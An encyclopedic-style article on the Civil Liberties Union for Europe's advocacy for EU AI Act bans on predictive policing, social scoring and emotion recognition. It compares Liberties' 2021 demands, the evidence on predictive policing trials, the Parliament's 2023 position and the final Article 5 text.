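# The Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the EU AI Act's bans on predictive policing, social scoring and emotion recognition

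## The Commission's 2021 proposal and what Liberties asked for

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in 2026. Most of the Act sets conditions for selling and using AI systems, but Article 5 bans some uses, and campaigners contested which uses it should cover. Three of the contested practices are predictive policing (forecasting who will offend or where crime will occur), social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character in a way that leads to worse treatment) and emotion recognition (inferring feelings or intentions from a face, a voice or other biometric data). In 2021 the Civil Liberties Union for Europe asked for some kind of ban on each.

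The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) is a non-governmental organisation that campaigns for human rights in the EU. According to the Sigrid Rausing Trust's *Grantee profile*, it grew out of an earlier association, the European Liberties Platform. It registered in Berlin in January 2017 and also has a presence in Brussels. Its members are national groups such as the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Germany's Society for Civil Rights. It counted 19 members in July 2021 and 22 in January 2025. Its *About us* page lists four ways of working: advocacy, support for members' court cases, public campaigns and communication training. Its work on AI law consists largely of policy papers, joint analyses with other NGOs and answers to Commission consultations. In July 2025, for example, it told the Commission which systems it thought should count as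 high-risk (Liberties, 2025). Liberties refuses money from government bodies but accepts grants from the Commission, which supplied just over half of its €1.6 million income in 2024, according to its annual report.

### How the proposal sorted AI systems

The European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Its main legal basis was the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market, and its design follows product safety law. A provider (whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) shows that the system meets a set of requirements, gives it a CE mark and may then sell it across the EU. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* presents this as a "risk-based approach", in which riskier systems face stricter rules.

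Commentators usually count four tiers of risk, which Liberties' *Maximizing Fundamental Rights Protections in the AI Act* (2025) labels unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Article 5 of the 2021 text listed four unacceptable uses: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

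A system was high-risk if it formed part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts, or if Annex III listed its use. The annex listed particular uses in eight areas, including education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Providers of high-risk systems had to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, design for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. They would generally certify their own compliance. Of the uses listed in the annex, only remote biometric identification needed an outside assessor. The Commission justified this limited role for outside assessors in recital 64 by arguing that professional certifiers had most of their experience in product safety.

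The limited-risk tier consisted of Article 52's transparency rules for some systems. For example, a chatbot's provider had to make clear that people were talking to a machine. The proposal placed no new duties on the remaining systems, though the Commission encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

The distinction between Article 5 and Annex III mattered most to Liberties. Article 5 banned the sale and use of the systems it covered, while the high-risk systems in Annex III could be sold throughout the EU if they met the requirements. Member states were not to put unjustified obstacles in the way of compliant systems (recital 67). Under recital 41, a high-risk label did not make a use lawful under other rules, such as data protection law, but campaigners who thought a practice wrong in itself still had little to gain from its inclusion in Annex III.

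Timing also mattered because any new ban under Article 5 had to go through the legislature. Article 7 would let the Commission later add uses to Annex III by itself, provided they fell within the eight existing areas, but the proposal gave it no such power over Article 5. As the European Audiovisual Observatory noted, the proposal then went to the Parliament and the member states under the ordinary legislative procedure. In that procedure, the directly elected Parliament votes on its amendments, and the Council, made up of national ministers, settles its own position. Negotiators for the two then meet the Commission in closed talks, called the trilogue, to agree on a single text, which both the Parliament and the Council must approve. As a regulation, the adopted text applies directly in every member state.

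### The July 2021 paper

Liberties published its *Recommendations on the Commission's AI Regulation Proposal* on 12 July 2021 as a contribution to the Commission's public consultation. Besides predictive policing, social scoring and emotion recognition, the paper dealt with facial recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and third-party assessment of high-risk systems. Liberties used the word "prohibit" or "prohibition" for each of the first three practices, but its requests differed. It wanted a complete ban on predictive policing. It wanted an existing ban on social scoring to bind more people, and a ban on emotion recognition that was limited to certain decisions and had exceptions.

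### Predictive policing

Liberties described how one such system worked in a Dutch pilot project. Police used cameras and other sensors to collect data on vehicles and their movements, an algorithm flagged suspicious activity, and officers stopped and checked the people concerned. Each vehicle received a risk score based partly on whether the people inside were of Eastern European origin.

The proposal put several forms of predictive policing in the high-risk tier, though it did not define the term. In recital 38 the Commission named police systems for individual risk assessments, and systems that predict offences by profiling people or by assessing the personality traits or past criminal behaviour of individuals or groups. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Police could therefore use such software if the provider met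 the high-risk requirements and the force followed the duties on users.

All of those descriptions concern people, so software that forecasts burglaries street by street from old crime reports, without profiling anyone, does not clearly fit any of them. On a plain reading, some place-based systems might have fallen outside the high-risk tier and its duties.

Liberties recommended "an outright prohibition of predictive policing systems", with no exceptions and no conditions about who uses the system or what follows from the forecast. This was the most far-reaching of its three demands, because it would have moved a whole class of police software from self-certified to illegal. It was also the least precisely drafted. Liberties described the systems as tools that calculate the likelihood of future crimes from massive sets of personal data, but did not say whether a crime map built on anonymous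 records would count. A legislator following the recommendation in 2021 would have had to write the definition. Liberties probably meant to include maps, since it complained in its 2025 paper that the ban the EU eventually adopted left out predictions about locations, groups and events.

### Social scoring

The Commission had already proposed a ban on social scoring. Article 5(1)(c) covered AI systems used by public authorities, or by others on their behalf, to rate people's trustworthiness over a period of time based on their social behaviour or their known or predicted personal characteristics. The ban applied only if the rating led to worse treatment. That treatment also had to occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

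In 2021 Liberties pointed to China as the place where governments rank people in this way. In 2025 it gave a European example, the algorithm that the French family allowance fund uses to detect errors in benefit payments. Liberties said the system seemed clearly to qualify as social scoring yet remained in use.

The 2021 wording may not have covered a fraud check that estimates the chance of a payment error. One would have to show that this estimate amounts to rating someone's trustworthiness, and that the resulting treatment is unjustified or belongs to an unrelated context. Recital 17 made this harder to argue because the Commission referred there to scoring "for general purpose", which fits a citizen score better than one agency's fraud check.

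Liberties demanded that the prohibition also apply to private actors, but did not ask to change these conditions. The demand amounts to little more than deleting "by public authorities or on their behalf" from the clause.

Suppose a letting company turns applicants away because software has scored their character from their social media posts. Article 5 as proposed did not cover the company. Without the seven words, it probably would have, because the posts have nothing to do with renting a flat. Liberties' amendment would not by itself have made it illegal for a bank to judge loan applicants by their repayment history, since the data and the decision belong to the same context. The proposal classed such credit scoring as high-risk.

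This request was the most modest of the three and the first to gain agreement. The Council of the EU extended the ban to private actors in its first compromise text, before the end of 2021.

### Emotion recognition

Article 3(34) of the proposal defined an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. This definition covered lie detection because it included intentions, but it excluded software that infers a writer's mood from the words of an email because it was limited to biometric data. Liberties' example from migration control was iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that tested software meant to detect deception in travellers' faces.

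Article 52(2) required the "user" of an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The "user" was the organisation operating the system, such as an employer or a shop. The article exempted police who lawfully used biometric categorisation to investigate crime, but it had no equivalent exemption for emotion recognition.

Liberties asked for a ban on emotion recognition in "important decisions", which it defined as those that "directly affect a person's life chances and access to opportunities". A decision would count as important if the system operated in the same areas as the high-risk systems in Annex III of the proposal. Liberties named employment, migration control, access to essential services and benefits, education and law enforcement. It wanted narrow exceptions, for instance where reading a patient's emotions is an important part of medical treatment, and exempted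 systems would be classed as high-risk.

Liberties misdescribed the proposal's rules for emotion recognition by police and migration authorities. It placed emotion recognition in the limited-risk tier and wrote that providers had no duties on human oversight or technical documentation, no minimum level of accuracy to meet and no conformity assessment to carry out. But recitals 38 and 39, which explain the high-risk entries for policing and migration respectively, both include polygraphs, similar tools and systems that detect a person's emotional state. Under Article 52(4), the duty to inform applied in addition to the high-risk requirements.

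So two of Liberties' own examples, iBorderCtrl and the testing of criminal suspects for signs of deception, involved uses that the Commission had classed as high-risk. Recruitment is similar, because Annex III classified systems by purpose rather than technique. Recital 36 covered AI for selecting job candidates, which would include software that selects them by their facial expressions. Liberties seems to have been partly aware of this, because elsewhere in the same paper it called border control systems high-risk and objected that their providers could assess themselves.

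The mistake matters because much of the emotion recognition that Liberties wanted to ban would have been classed as high-risk anyway. For those uses, the dispute was whether self-certification is enough for a system such as a lie detector at a border. But Liberties referred to the areas of Annex III, not the specific uses listed within them, so its demand would also have covered unlisted uses in those areas. A camera that picks out inattentive students in a lecture is a likely example, because recital 35 referred to admissions and tests, and a system that only monitors attention is used for neither.

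Liberties did not ask for a ban on emotion recognition outside the Annex III areas. A shop that analysed customers' faces to see how they liked a display would still only have had to inform them.

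## The case for the bans, 2021 to 2023: arguments, evidence and allies

Liberties argued for the three bans in its July 2021 paper. *4 Benefits And 4 Drawbacks Of Predictive Policing*, its explainer for general readers, covers predictive policing at greater length. Together, the two texts contain five objections to predictive policing: police records reflect past discrimination, the forecasts are inaccurate, officers cannot account for decisions based on software, collecting personal data invades privacy, and forecasts about individuals undermine the presumption of innocence.

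### How biased records can reinforce themselves

Police records cover only the offences that officers found or victims reported. In its explainer, Liberties said this creates a vicious circle in which heavy policing of a minority district produces more records there, and those records then justify more policing.

In an invented example, two districts, North and South, each have 100 drug offences a month. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol detects five offences a month wherever it works. Six patrols happen to work in North and four in South, so the police record 30 offences in North and 20 in South. Software that uses only these records rates North as riskier. If commanders then move one patrol a month to the district with the higher count, North has seven patrols in the second month, and the police record 35 offences there and 15 in South. By the fifth month all ten patrols are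 in North, and the police record 50 offences there and none in South, although each district still has 100 a month.

The outcome depends on how commanders use the forecast. If they divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split would stay at six to four, so the software would preserve the original disparity without widening it. The outcome also depends on how offences enter the records, because police find most drug offences by looking for them, whereas householders report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby.

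The loop should therefore be strongest for drug offences. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, describes a simulation of this kind, in which researchers fed drug-arrest records from Oakland, California, into a forecasting model. The model would have concentrated patrols in mostly Black neighbourhoods. European police mainly use such software against domestic burglary and car theft, according to Storbeck's *Artificial intelligence and predictive policing* (2022), a paper for the European Crime Prevention Network. The loop is probably weaker for those crimes, though not absent, since many victims never go to the police.

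The Dutch vehicle-scoring pilot that Liberties cited in 2021 discriminated more directly. Its risk score used Eastern European origin as an indicator, so better crime records would not have removed the discrimination. The police would have had to remove the indicator and any stand-in for it, such as a foreign number plate.

### Does predictive policing work?

In its 2021 paper, Liberties wrote that there was little evidence that predictive policing worked. It also made the much stronger claim that evidence had shown the technology to be "ineffective and inaccurate". But its own explainer reports favourable results from two Californian cities.

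Burglaries in Santa Cruz fell by 19% over six months, according to the explainer. The City of Santa Cruz's *Predictive Policing* gives smaller falls of 11% compared with the previous six months and 4% compared with the same months of 2010. The 19% probably comes from Government Technology's *Predictive Policing a Success in Santa Cruz, Calif*, which compares property theft in the first half of 2012 with the first half of 2011. None of these comparisons had a control group. Burglaries had also been heading for a record before the project began, as the Santa Cruz Police Department acknowledged in *Predictive Policing 5 Month Overview* (2011), so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

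The Los Angeles evidence is better. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the model behind PredPol, a commercial product that its maker renamed Geolitica in 2021. The model divides a city into squares of 150 by 150 metres and calculates a risk score for each:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-run crime rate, and the sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime, which occurred at time tᵢ. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how fast the effect fades. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks.

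In three police divisions, the software and a human crime analyst each marked 20 squares per shift. A random draw decided which map officers received each day, and the officers did not know that there were two kinds. The divisions contributed 510 test days in total. On the software's days, 4.2% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles happened inside the marked squares, compared with 2.2% on the analysts' days. Mohler and colleagues gave a baseline for only one division, where squares chosen at random would have contained 1.0% of these crimes.

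The software forecast crime better than the analysts did, but it is less clear that it prevented more crime. Mohler and colleagues reported that crime fell by an average of 7.4% "as a function of patrol time" when officers used the software's map. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, gives this as the reduction per 1,000 minutes of patrol and rates the programme "Promising". When officers used the analysts' maps, the reduction was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

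The random draw decided which map officers carried, but not how long they spent in the squares. They patrolled the squares when they had time, and they had more time on days with little crime. That could make patrols look effective under either map, though it would not explain why the link between patrols and lower crime was stronger with the software's map.

A simple count of crimes shows almost no difference between the two maps. The Foothill division recorded 346 crimes on the 62 days when officers used the software's map and 347 on the 62 days when they used the analyst's. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and deterrence on one day may carry over to the next. But they make the explainer's other Los Angeles figure, a 12% fall in property crime in Foothill, weaker evidence for the software. Officers there used the analyst's map half the time, so the fall cannot simply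 be credited to the algorithm. R Street Institute adds that several of the trial's researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

In October 2023, the American news outlet The Markup published a much less favourable test, *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software*, which compared Geolitica's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there between February and December 2018. Plainfield's officers had hardly used the software, so patrols were unlikely to have deterred the forecast crimes. The Markup's reporters removed the 129 forecasts whose locations police had visited, which left 23,631. They counted a forecast as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in the predicted square during the predicted shift. Fewer than one in 200 forecasts were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

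These rates are less bad than they sound, because the software issued 80 forecasts a day in a town with about one relevant crime a day. Even if it had predicted every crime, only about 1.4% of its forecasts would have been correct, unless several of them covered the same crime.

Mohler and colleagues used a different measure, the share of crimes that happened inside a forecast square. By that measure, the software caught 34 of 336 crimes in Plainfield, or 10%. This is higher than in Los Angeles, but it doesn't show that the software worked better in Plainfield, where the reporters used larger squares and the forecasts may have covered more of the town. The Los Angeles software would also have done poorly on The Markup's measure. In the Southwest division, it marked about 4,680 squares over the 117 days when officers did not have its map, and 46 crimes happened inside them, roughly one for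 every 100 squares. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

The Markup judged the forecasts slightly better than choosing locations at random, but it had no human forecasts to compare them with. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had also bought the software, wrote in a thesis that many officers believed their experience led them to similar predictions. The accompanying news story, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), also reports that none of the 38 police departments in its investigation could point to an arrest that came directly from a forecast.

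Other evaluations that R Street Institute summarises are mostly discouraging. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. A 2024 review of place-based forecasting screened 161 studies and found six that met its strictest standard of evidence. Chicago kept a list that scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. An evaluation of the list's first version found no reduction in gun violence, and people on it were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot.

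Liberties was therefore right that there was little evidence of effectiveness. Its stronger claim is overstated for place-based software, which forecast more accurately than human analysts in the best available trial. Most of this evidence is American and of little use for judging how well particular European systems work.

### If the forecasts were accurate

If the tools worked, the objection about accuracy would disappear, but they could still discriminate. In its explainer, Liberties imagines two teenagers who both smoke marijuana, one in a district with little recorded crime and one in a district with a lot. Police catch the second teenager because they patrol that district more. The two have done the same thing, so the difference in treatment is unfair even if the second district really has more crime.

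Liberties objects on presumption-of-innocence grounds that the police treat people as suspects because of what they might do. This objection applies even when the forecasts are accurate. A defender of the software could reply that the presumption mainly governs criminal proceedings, and that police have always watched people they suspect. Privacy also remains a concern, since an accurate forecast about a person may require more personal data.

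Liberties feared that officers would rely on forecasts they did not understand and so fail to notice bias. A disclosure rule could partly answer this accountability objection, because some of the obscurity comes from commercial secrecy. Storbeck notes that police forecasting seldom uses deep learning, the technique behind the AI systems that are hardest to explain, and the published Los Angeles formula fits on one line. But disclosure would not stop officers from deferring to a computer out of habit.

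Some of these objections do not apply to place-based tools. Liberties accepted that maps built from anonymised arrest data probably pose no risk to privacy, and its argument about the presumption of innocence concerned predictions about individuals. The remaining objections to crime maps are bias, inaccuracy and weak accountability, which vary from one system to another. Liberties' arguments therefore make a much stronger case for banning predictions about individuals than for banning all crime maps.

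### Regulation instead of a ban

In a June 2022 paper, Storbeck, then an intern at the secretariat of the EU-funded European Crime Prevention Network, argued for regulation rather than a ban. The paper did not necessarily represent official EU opinion. Storbeck agreed with the critics about most of the problems, including biased data, feedback loops and opaque software, but thought a ban would do little to help because prejudice existed long before AI. Storbeck recommended explainable algorithms and a right for citizens to know when police use them in their area.

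A complete ban would also have ended existing programmes. Storbeck listed the Netherlands, Germany, Austria, France, Estonia and Romania among the countries that used predictive policing. The Dutch police ran a national system that combined crime records with demographic and economic data to produce heat maps. Estonia and Romania also made predictions about individuals.

Liberties' explainer says that human analysts have prejudices too, which is a point in Storbeck's favour. A police force that gives up its software may return to biased maps drawn by hand. Whether a ban helps therefore depends on whether software makes the bias worse, as in the invented example above, or only reproduces it. The Los Angeles trial compared software with analysts on crime, and its accuracy results do not show which is true.

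Liberties had two replies. First, it doubted that regulation would be strict enough, because providers would assess their own compliance, and it thought companies eager to sell would treat this as a box-ticking exercise. This is a good argument against self-assessment, but outside assessment, which Liberties also asked for, would address the problem without a ban. Second, it argued that police should spend the money on better relations with local communities, since people who trust the police give them information. That would be a reason for police not to buy the software, but a legislator would need a further reason to ban it.

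### Reading emotions from faces

The argument against emotion recognition relies more on accuracy. Liberties called the technology unreliable because the facial movements that express emotion vary strongly between cultures. It linked to a 2019 review, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, of research on facial expressions. A scowl is good evidence of anger only if angry people usually scowl and other people seldom do. Barrett and colleagues concluded that neither pattern is reliable enough to infer a person's emotion from the face alone.

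This is a deeper problem than a high error rate, because developers can often improve a system with more or better data, but not if the face does not contain the information. The review is a limited argument for a ban, though, because it concerned facial movements, while the Commission's definition of emotion recognition also covered voices and other biometric data.

Liberties also cited a study of racial bias by Lauren Rhue, who ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. On average, both rated Black players as showing more negative emotions than white players. In a job or police interview, such a difference could count against someone because of their race. Developers might be able to reduce it, but a system that was equally unreliable for everyone would still be a poor basis for judging people in either setting.

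Liberties wanted to allow some medical uses of emotion recognition, which may seem inconsistent if the technology does not work. It could be defended on the grounds that a doctor can check the reading against what the patient says and does, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn that a camera misread them. Liberties did not make this argument, or say whether it would still object to using emotion recognition in important decisions if the systems became accurate.

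### Social scoring by private actors

Liberties argued that the ban on social scoring should also bind private actors, because social scoring violates values such as the rights to privacy and reputation. The reasoning is that a damaging score harms a person in much the same way whether a ministry or a company produces it. The argument was short, and Liberties offered no empirical evidence for it.

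Elsewhere in the same paper, Liberties wanted more transparency from public authorities than from private companies because people cannot opt out of public services as they can with private ones. That difference might justify a ban that applied only to the state, but it is weak where people have little real choice, for instance when most landlords in a city use the same scoring company. Liberties could have strengthened its case by saying so.

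### The joint statements

Liberties was not central to the coalition for these bans at first. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and 119 other organisations launched a joint statement on 30 November 2021, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). Amnesty International's copy of the statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), does not list Liberties among the signatories, but it does list one of its members, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

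The signatories asked for more than Liberties had in July. They wanted to ban emotion recognition in general, without Liberties' medical exception or its limit to important decisions, and to include systems that use non-biometric physical or behavioural data. They wanted the ban on social scoring to cover private actors and to drop the references to "trustworthiness" and to scoring over a period of time. Those changes would have made it easier to apply the ban to a system that judges people on a single occasion. They also wanted a way to add prohibited practices later without a new law.

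In March 2022 EDRi and Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation, coordinated a statement solely about predictive policing. The Irish council signed again, but Liberties is not among the 45 signatories listed in Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI* or the 52 listed in Fair Trials' *AI Act*.

This coalition answered the question Liberties had left open by explicitly including forecasts about places. It argued that these systems mark locations as well as people as criminal, and so extended the presumption of innocence further than Liberties' explainer had. It also claimed that discrimination was so ingrained in police data that "all such systems" would reinforce it. If true, this would answer the case for regulating the systems instead of banning them, because no audit could make one acceptable. But the claim covers every system, and it is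 harder to defend for maps based on burglaries that victims report.

Liberties joined the coalition's public demands in 2023, as the trilogue began. In July, it was one of about 150 organisations that signed a statement published as Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023). The signatories called for a ban on predictive systems aimed at individuals, groups or places, and a ban on emotion recognition with no stated exceptions. The demand on emotion recognition was broader than the one Liberties had made in 2021. In September, Liberties signed an EDRi-coordinated statement on police technology. Its annex, reproduced in Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations*, repeated both demands.

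The open letter that Liberties itself wrote that month, with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Civic Forum, had a different focus. Statewatch published the letter, *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, and more than 60 organisations signed it. Its three main demands were that users of every high-risk system should have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, that providers should not be able to decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk area was exempt, and that the Act should not exclude national security. Simon and Day, two Liberties staff members, made similar points about impact assessments and national security in an opinion piece, *To protect our rights, the EU AI Act must include rule of law safeguards*.

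The letter's national security demand affected the three bans, although the letter did not ask for any of them. The Council wanted to exclude AI developed or used for national security from the whole Act, including the bans in Article 5. A government could then have used a prohibited system if it could class the use as national security. The other two demands mattered most for systems that the negotiators chose not to ban.

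Liberties addressed the bans again during the prolonged final negotiation, when it signed the letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU: AI Act negotiators must not trade away our rights*. The signatories accused member states of trying to keep most forms of predictive policing legal and to preserve AI lie detectors for police and migration authorities. They also wrote that predictive policing tools were known to be ineffective at keeping people safe, a stronger claim than the trials had established.

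## The Parliament's 2023 position and the final text

In December 2022 the Council widened the ban on social scoring but proposed no ban on predictive policing or emotion recognition. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to ban both. The trilogue negotiators kept the Parliament's two bans but narrowed them.

### How the Parliament reached its position

The Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache led the Parliament's work. Their draft report of April 2022 added a ban on predicting crime through risk assessments of individuals. The digital rights group Access Now welcomed this in *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act*, but objected that the draft left emotion recognition and forecasts about places and groups out of its bans.

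On 11 May 2023 the internal market and civil liberties committees extended the ban on predictive policing to groups and voted to ban some uses of emotion recognition. Fair Trials' *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban on “discriminatory and unjust” predictive policing* records the reasons the two lead members had given for banning predictive policing. Tudorache thought it conflicted with the presumption of innocence. Benifei agreed, and also cited the risk of discrimination and the lack of evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

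The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, go a little further than the committee text that Fair Trials printed in May. They cover predictions of administrative offences as well as crimes, and recital 26a mentions systems that predict fraud.

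The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* records that the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*.

| Practice | Liberties' demand, 2021 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
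|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Extend the proposed ban to private actors | Bans "evaluation or classification of natural persons or groups thereof" over time, by anyone, if it leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context (amendment 218) | Almost the same wording, with the same conditions (Article 5(1)(c)) |
| Predictive policing | Ban it outright | Bans assessing people or groups, or predicting offences, from profiling, from "personality traits and characteristics, including the person's location", or from "past criminal behaviour" (amendment 224) | Bans predicting that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their traits and characteristics, with an exception for supporting some human assessments (Article 5(1)(d)) |
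| Emotion recognition | Ban it in important decisions, with narrow exceptions such as medical treatment | Bans inferring emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education, with no exceptions (amendment 226) | Bans inferring emotions in workplaces and education, except for "medical or safety reasons" (Article 5(1)(f)) |

### Did the Parliament vote to ban crime maps?

Reich and Day's *EU AI Act*, written for Liberties after the June vote, said the Parliament's version banned predictive policing based on "profiling, location data, or an individual's previous criminal history". Many readers would take this ban to include crime maps. Aszódi's *EU Parliament vote on AI Act*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, described the same ban as applying to predictive policing based on profiling people.

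Aszódi's description fits the text better. Amendment 224 mentions location only once, as an example of a person's characteristics. The ban would therefore have covered software that rated someone as a likely burglar because of the estate they lived on, and probably also software that rated the estate's residents as a group. But a map that forecasts burglaries from the dates and addresses of earlier ones does not rate anyone.

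One argument for the wider reading is that the amendment also covered predictions that an offence would occur, if they were based on the past criminal behaviour of groups. A campaigner could say that a map of recorded crime shows how a neighbourhood behaves. But police often do not know who committed a burglary, so the map records events rather than the behaviour of any particular group.

The Parliament's changes to the high-risk list support the narrower reading. The Parliament based the ban largely on two of the Commission's high-risk entries for policing, which it then deleted from Annex III. Those entries had not clearly covered crime maps. The Parliament probably left crime maps out of the high-risk tier too, since the closest entry it kept concerned crime analytics "regarding natural persons".

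So the Parliament's position already fell short of the outright ban Liberties had requested in 2021. Reich and Day did not mention this. They called the draft a victory for human rights, and none of their four criticisms concerned the scope of the three bans:

- The draft left systems that were neither banned nor high-risk almost unregulated.
- It did not ban the profiling of migrants and asylum seekers by sensitive characteristics.
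- It gave people no right to an explanation of decisions made with systems below the high-risk tier.
- It did not let public interest organisations represent people in complaints.

### The limits of the final policing ban

The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the final wording of Article 5(1)(d). The negotiators removed the Parliament's references to groups, location and past criminal behaviour. They also removed administrative offences, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban therefore covers only criminal ones. They added the word "solely" and an exception.

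The Act uses the definition of profiling from data protection law, which covers almost any computer-generated risk score for an individual. Most cases therefore depend on whether the prediction is based on anything besides profiling.

Under Recital 42 of the final text, published by the Council of the EU, nobody should be judged solely on characteristics such as nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, debt or type of car, without a reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts and a human assessment. Neither the recital nor the article specifies how much evidence is enough. A police force might therefore add one weak input, such as an old complaint that led nowhere, and argue that its score no longer depends solely on profiling. The Commission discussed this question in its 2025 guidelines.

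The exception covers software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, provided the assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The facts must come before the software's contribution, so an officer cannot bring a banned score within the exception just by reviewing it.

Campaigners seldom mention that the ban on using these systems does not fully bind Denmark or Ireland. Recitals 40 and 41 set out these exceptions, which exist because both countries have special arrangements on EU police and criminal justice law. Denmark is exempt where the ban governs how national authorities process personal data for police and criminal justice work. Ireland is exempt only where the underlying EU rules on police or judicial cooperation do not bind it. The ban on selling the systems still applies in both countries.

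### Three invented police tools

A city's police might buy software that uses only age and postcode to score each resident's chance of committing a burglary in the next year. Article 5 bans this score because it predicts individual offending from personal characteristics alone. The exception does not apply, since the police have no facts connecting any of the residents to a crime. The Parliament's version would also have banned the score.

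The police also have a hot-spot map, which uses the times and addresses of reported burglaries to mark the streets where another burglary is most likely. Article 5 allows the map because it does not assess a person. Recital 42 confirms that the ban does not cover analysis that does not rely on profiling individuals, and gives the example of customs software used to find drugs along known trafficking routes. On a plain reading, the map is not high-risk either.

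A harder case is a map that also uses the home addresses of people with burglary convictions. It processes personal data, but its output concerns streets. The final ban applies only to risk assessments of people. The Parliament's version might have covered the map, because it banned predictions of offences based on people's past criminal behaviour.

In a final example, detectives investigating a series of burglaries have six suspects, each linked to a break-in by a fingerprint, a witness or phone records. Software reads the case files and ranks the suspects by how strongly the evidence connects them to the series. The final text allows this because the software supports an assessment that already rests on facts about a crime. The Parliament would probably have allowed it too, since it kept the profiling of people during criminal investigations in the high-risk tier.

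The Parliament's text would have banned the police from using old case files to rank everyone once convicted of burglary by their chance of reoffending. The final text is less clear. The police could argue that a conviction is an objective fact linked to a crime, so the ranking does not depend solely on profiling. An opponent could reply that no fact links anyone on the list to a new offence. The police have the stronger argument, because the final Annex III treats systems that assess past criminal behaviour as high-risk, which implies that at least some of them are legal. For tools aimed at individuals, this is probably the largest difference between the Parliament's ban and the one the EU adopted.

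Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems*, written before the final text was public, called the deal "a small victory" but said it was significantly weaker than the Parliament's version. Fair Trials mainly objected that the ban omitted geographic systems, which it said police forces across Europe used widely. The deal was significantly weaker on predictions about individuals and groups, but the Parliament's text had probably not banned ordinary crime maps either.

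### Emotion recognition

The Parliament's ban on emotion recognition covered four of the five areas that Liberties had named in 2021, although it may have covered migration control only at borders. It left out access to essential services and benefits, so it would not have stopped a welfare office from judging claimants by their facial expressions. The final ban does not prohibit this either, because it covers only employment and education.

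The Parliament's version was also less clear about lie detectors than it seemed. The Parliament removed systems that detect a person's emotional state from the high-risk entries for police and migration authorities, presumably because it now wanted to ban them. But it kept "polygraphs and similar tools" in those entries, provided that other laws permitted their use. The makers of a system like iBorderCtrl, the border project Liberties had criticised, could have argued that their software detected deception, not emotion. The final Act leaves both kinds of system legal for police and border authorities, subject to the high-risk rules.

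The Parliament justified its ban in recital 26c by citing the technology's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had identified the same three problems in the 2019 review that Liberties cited. Recital 44 of the final Act keeps all three, then explains the narrower ban by pointing to the imbalance of power at work and in education.

García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, finds this hard to follow because unreliable systems can cause harm elsewhere too, and the imbalance of power is even greater in migration and policing. The objection is strong, since Recital 44 gives no reason for treating a job interview more strictly than a police interview. The ability of police to check a reading against other evidence would not justify the difference, because employers can do that too.

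The medical exception resembles the one Liberties had proposed. It would allow, for example, a school therapist to use a system designed for treatment. Liberties had not proposed the safety exception, which might cover a device that warns when a crane operator is panicking. Article 5 does not define "safety", so an employer could claim that software for spotting angry workers prevents fights. Recital 44 makes that claim harder to defend because it limits the exception to systems sold "strictly" for medical or safety reasons.

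In one respect the Act does more than Liberties requested. In 2021 Liberties accepted that a shop could analyse its customers' emotions if it told them. The Parliament proposed to classify emotion recognition as high-risk wherever it was not banned, subject to a test of significant risk, and the final Act also lists it as high-risk in Annex III. The supplier of the shop's system therefore has duties that include documentation and human oversight.

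### Social scoring and credit for the campaign

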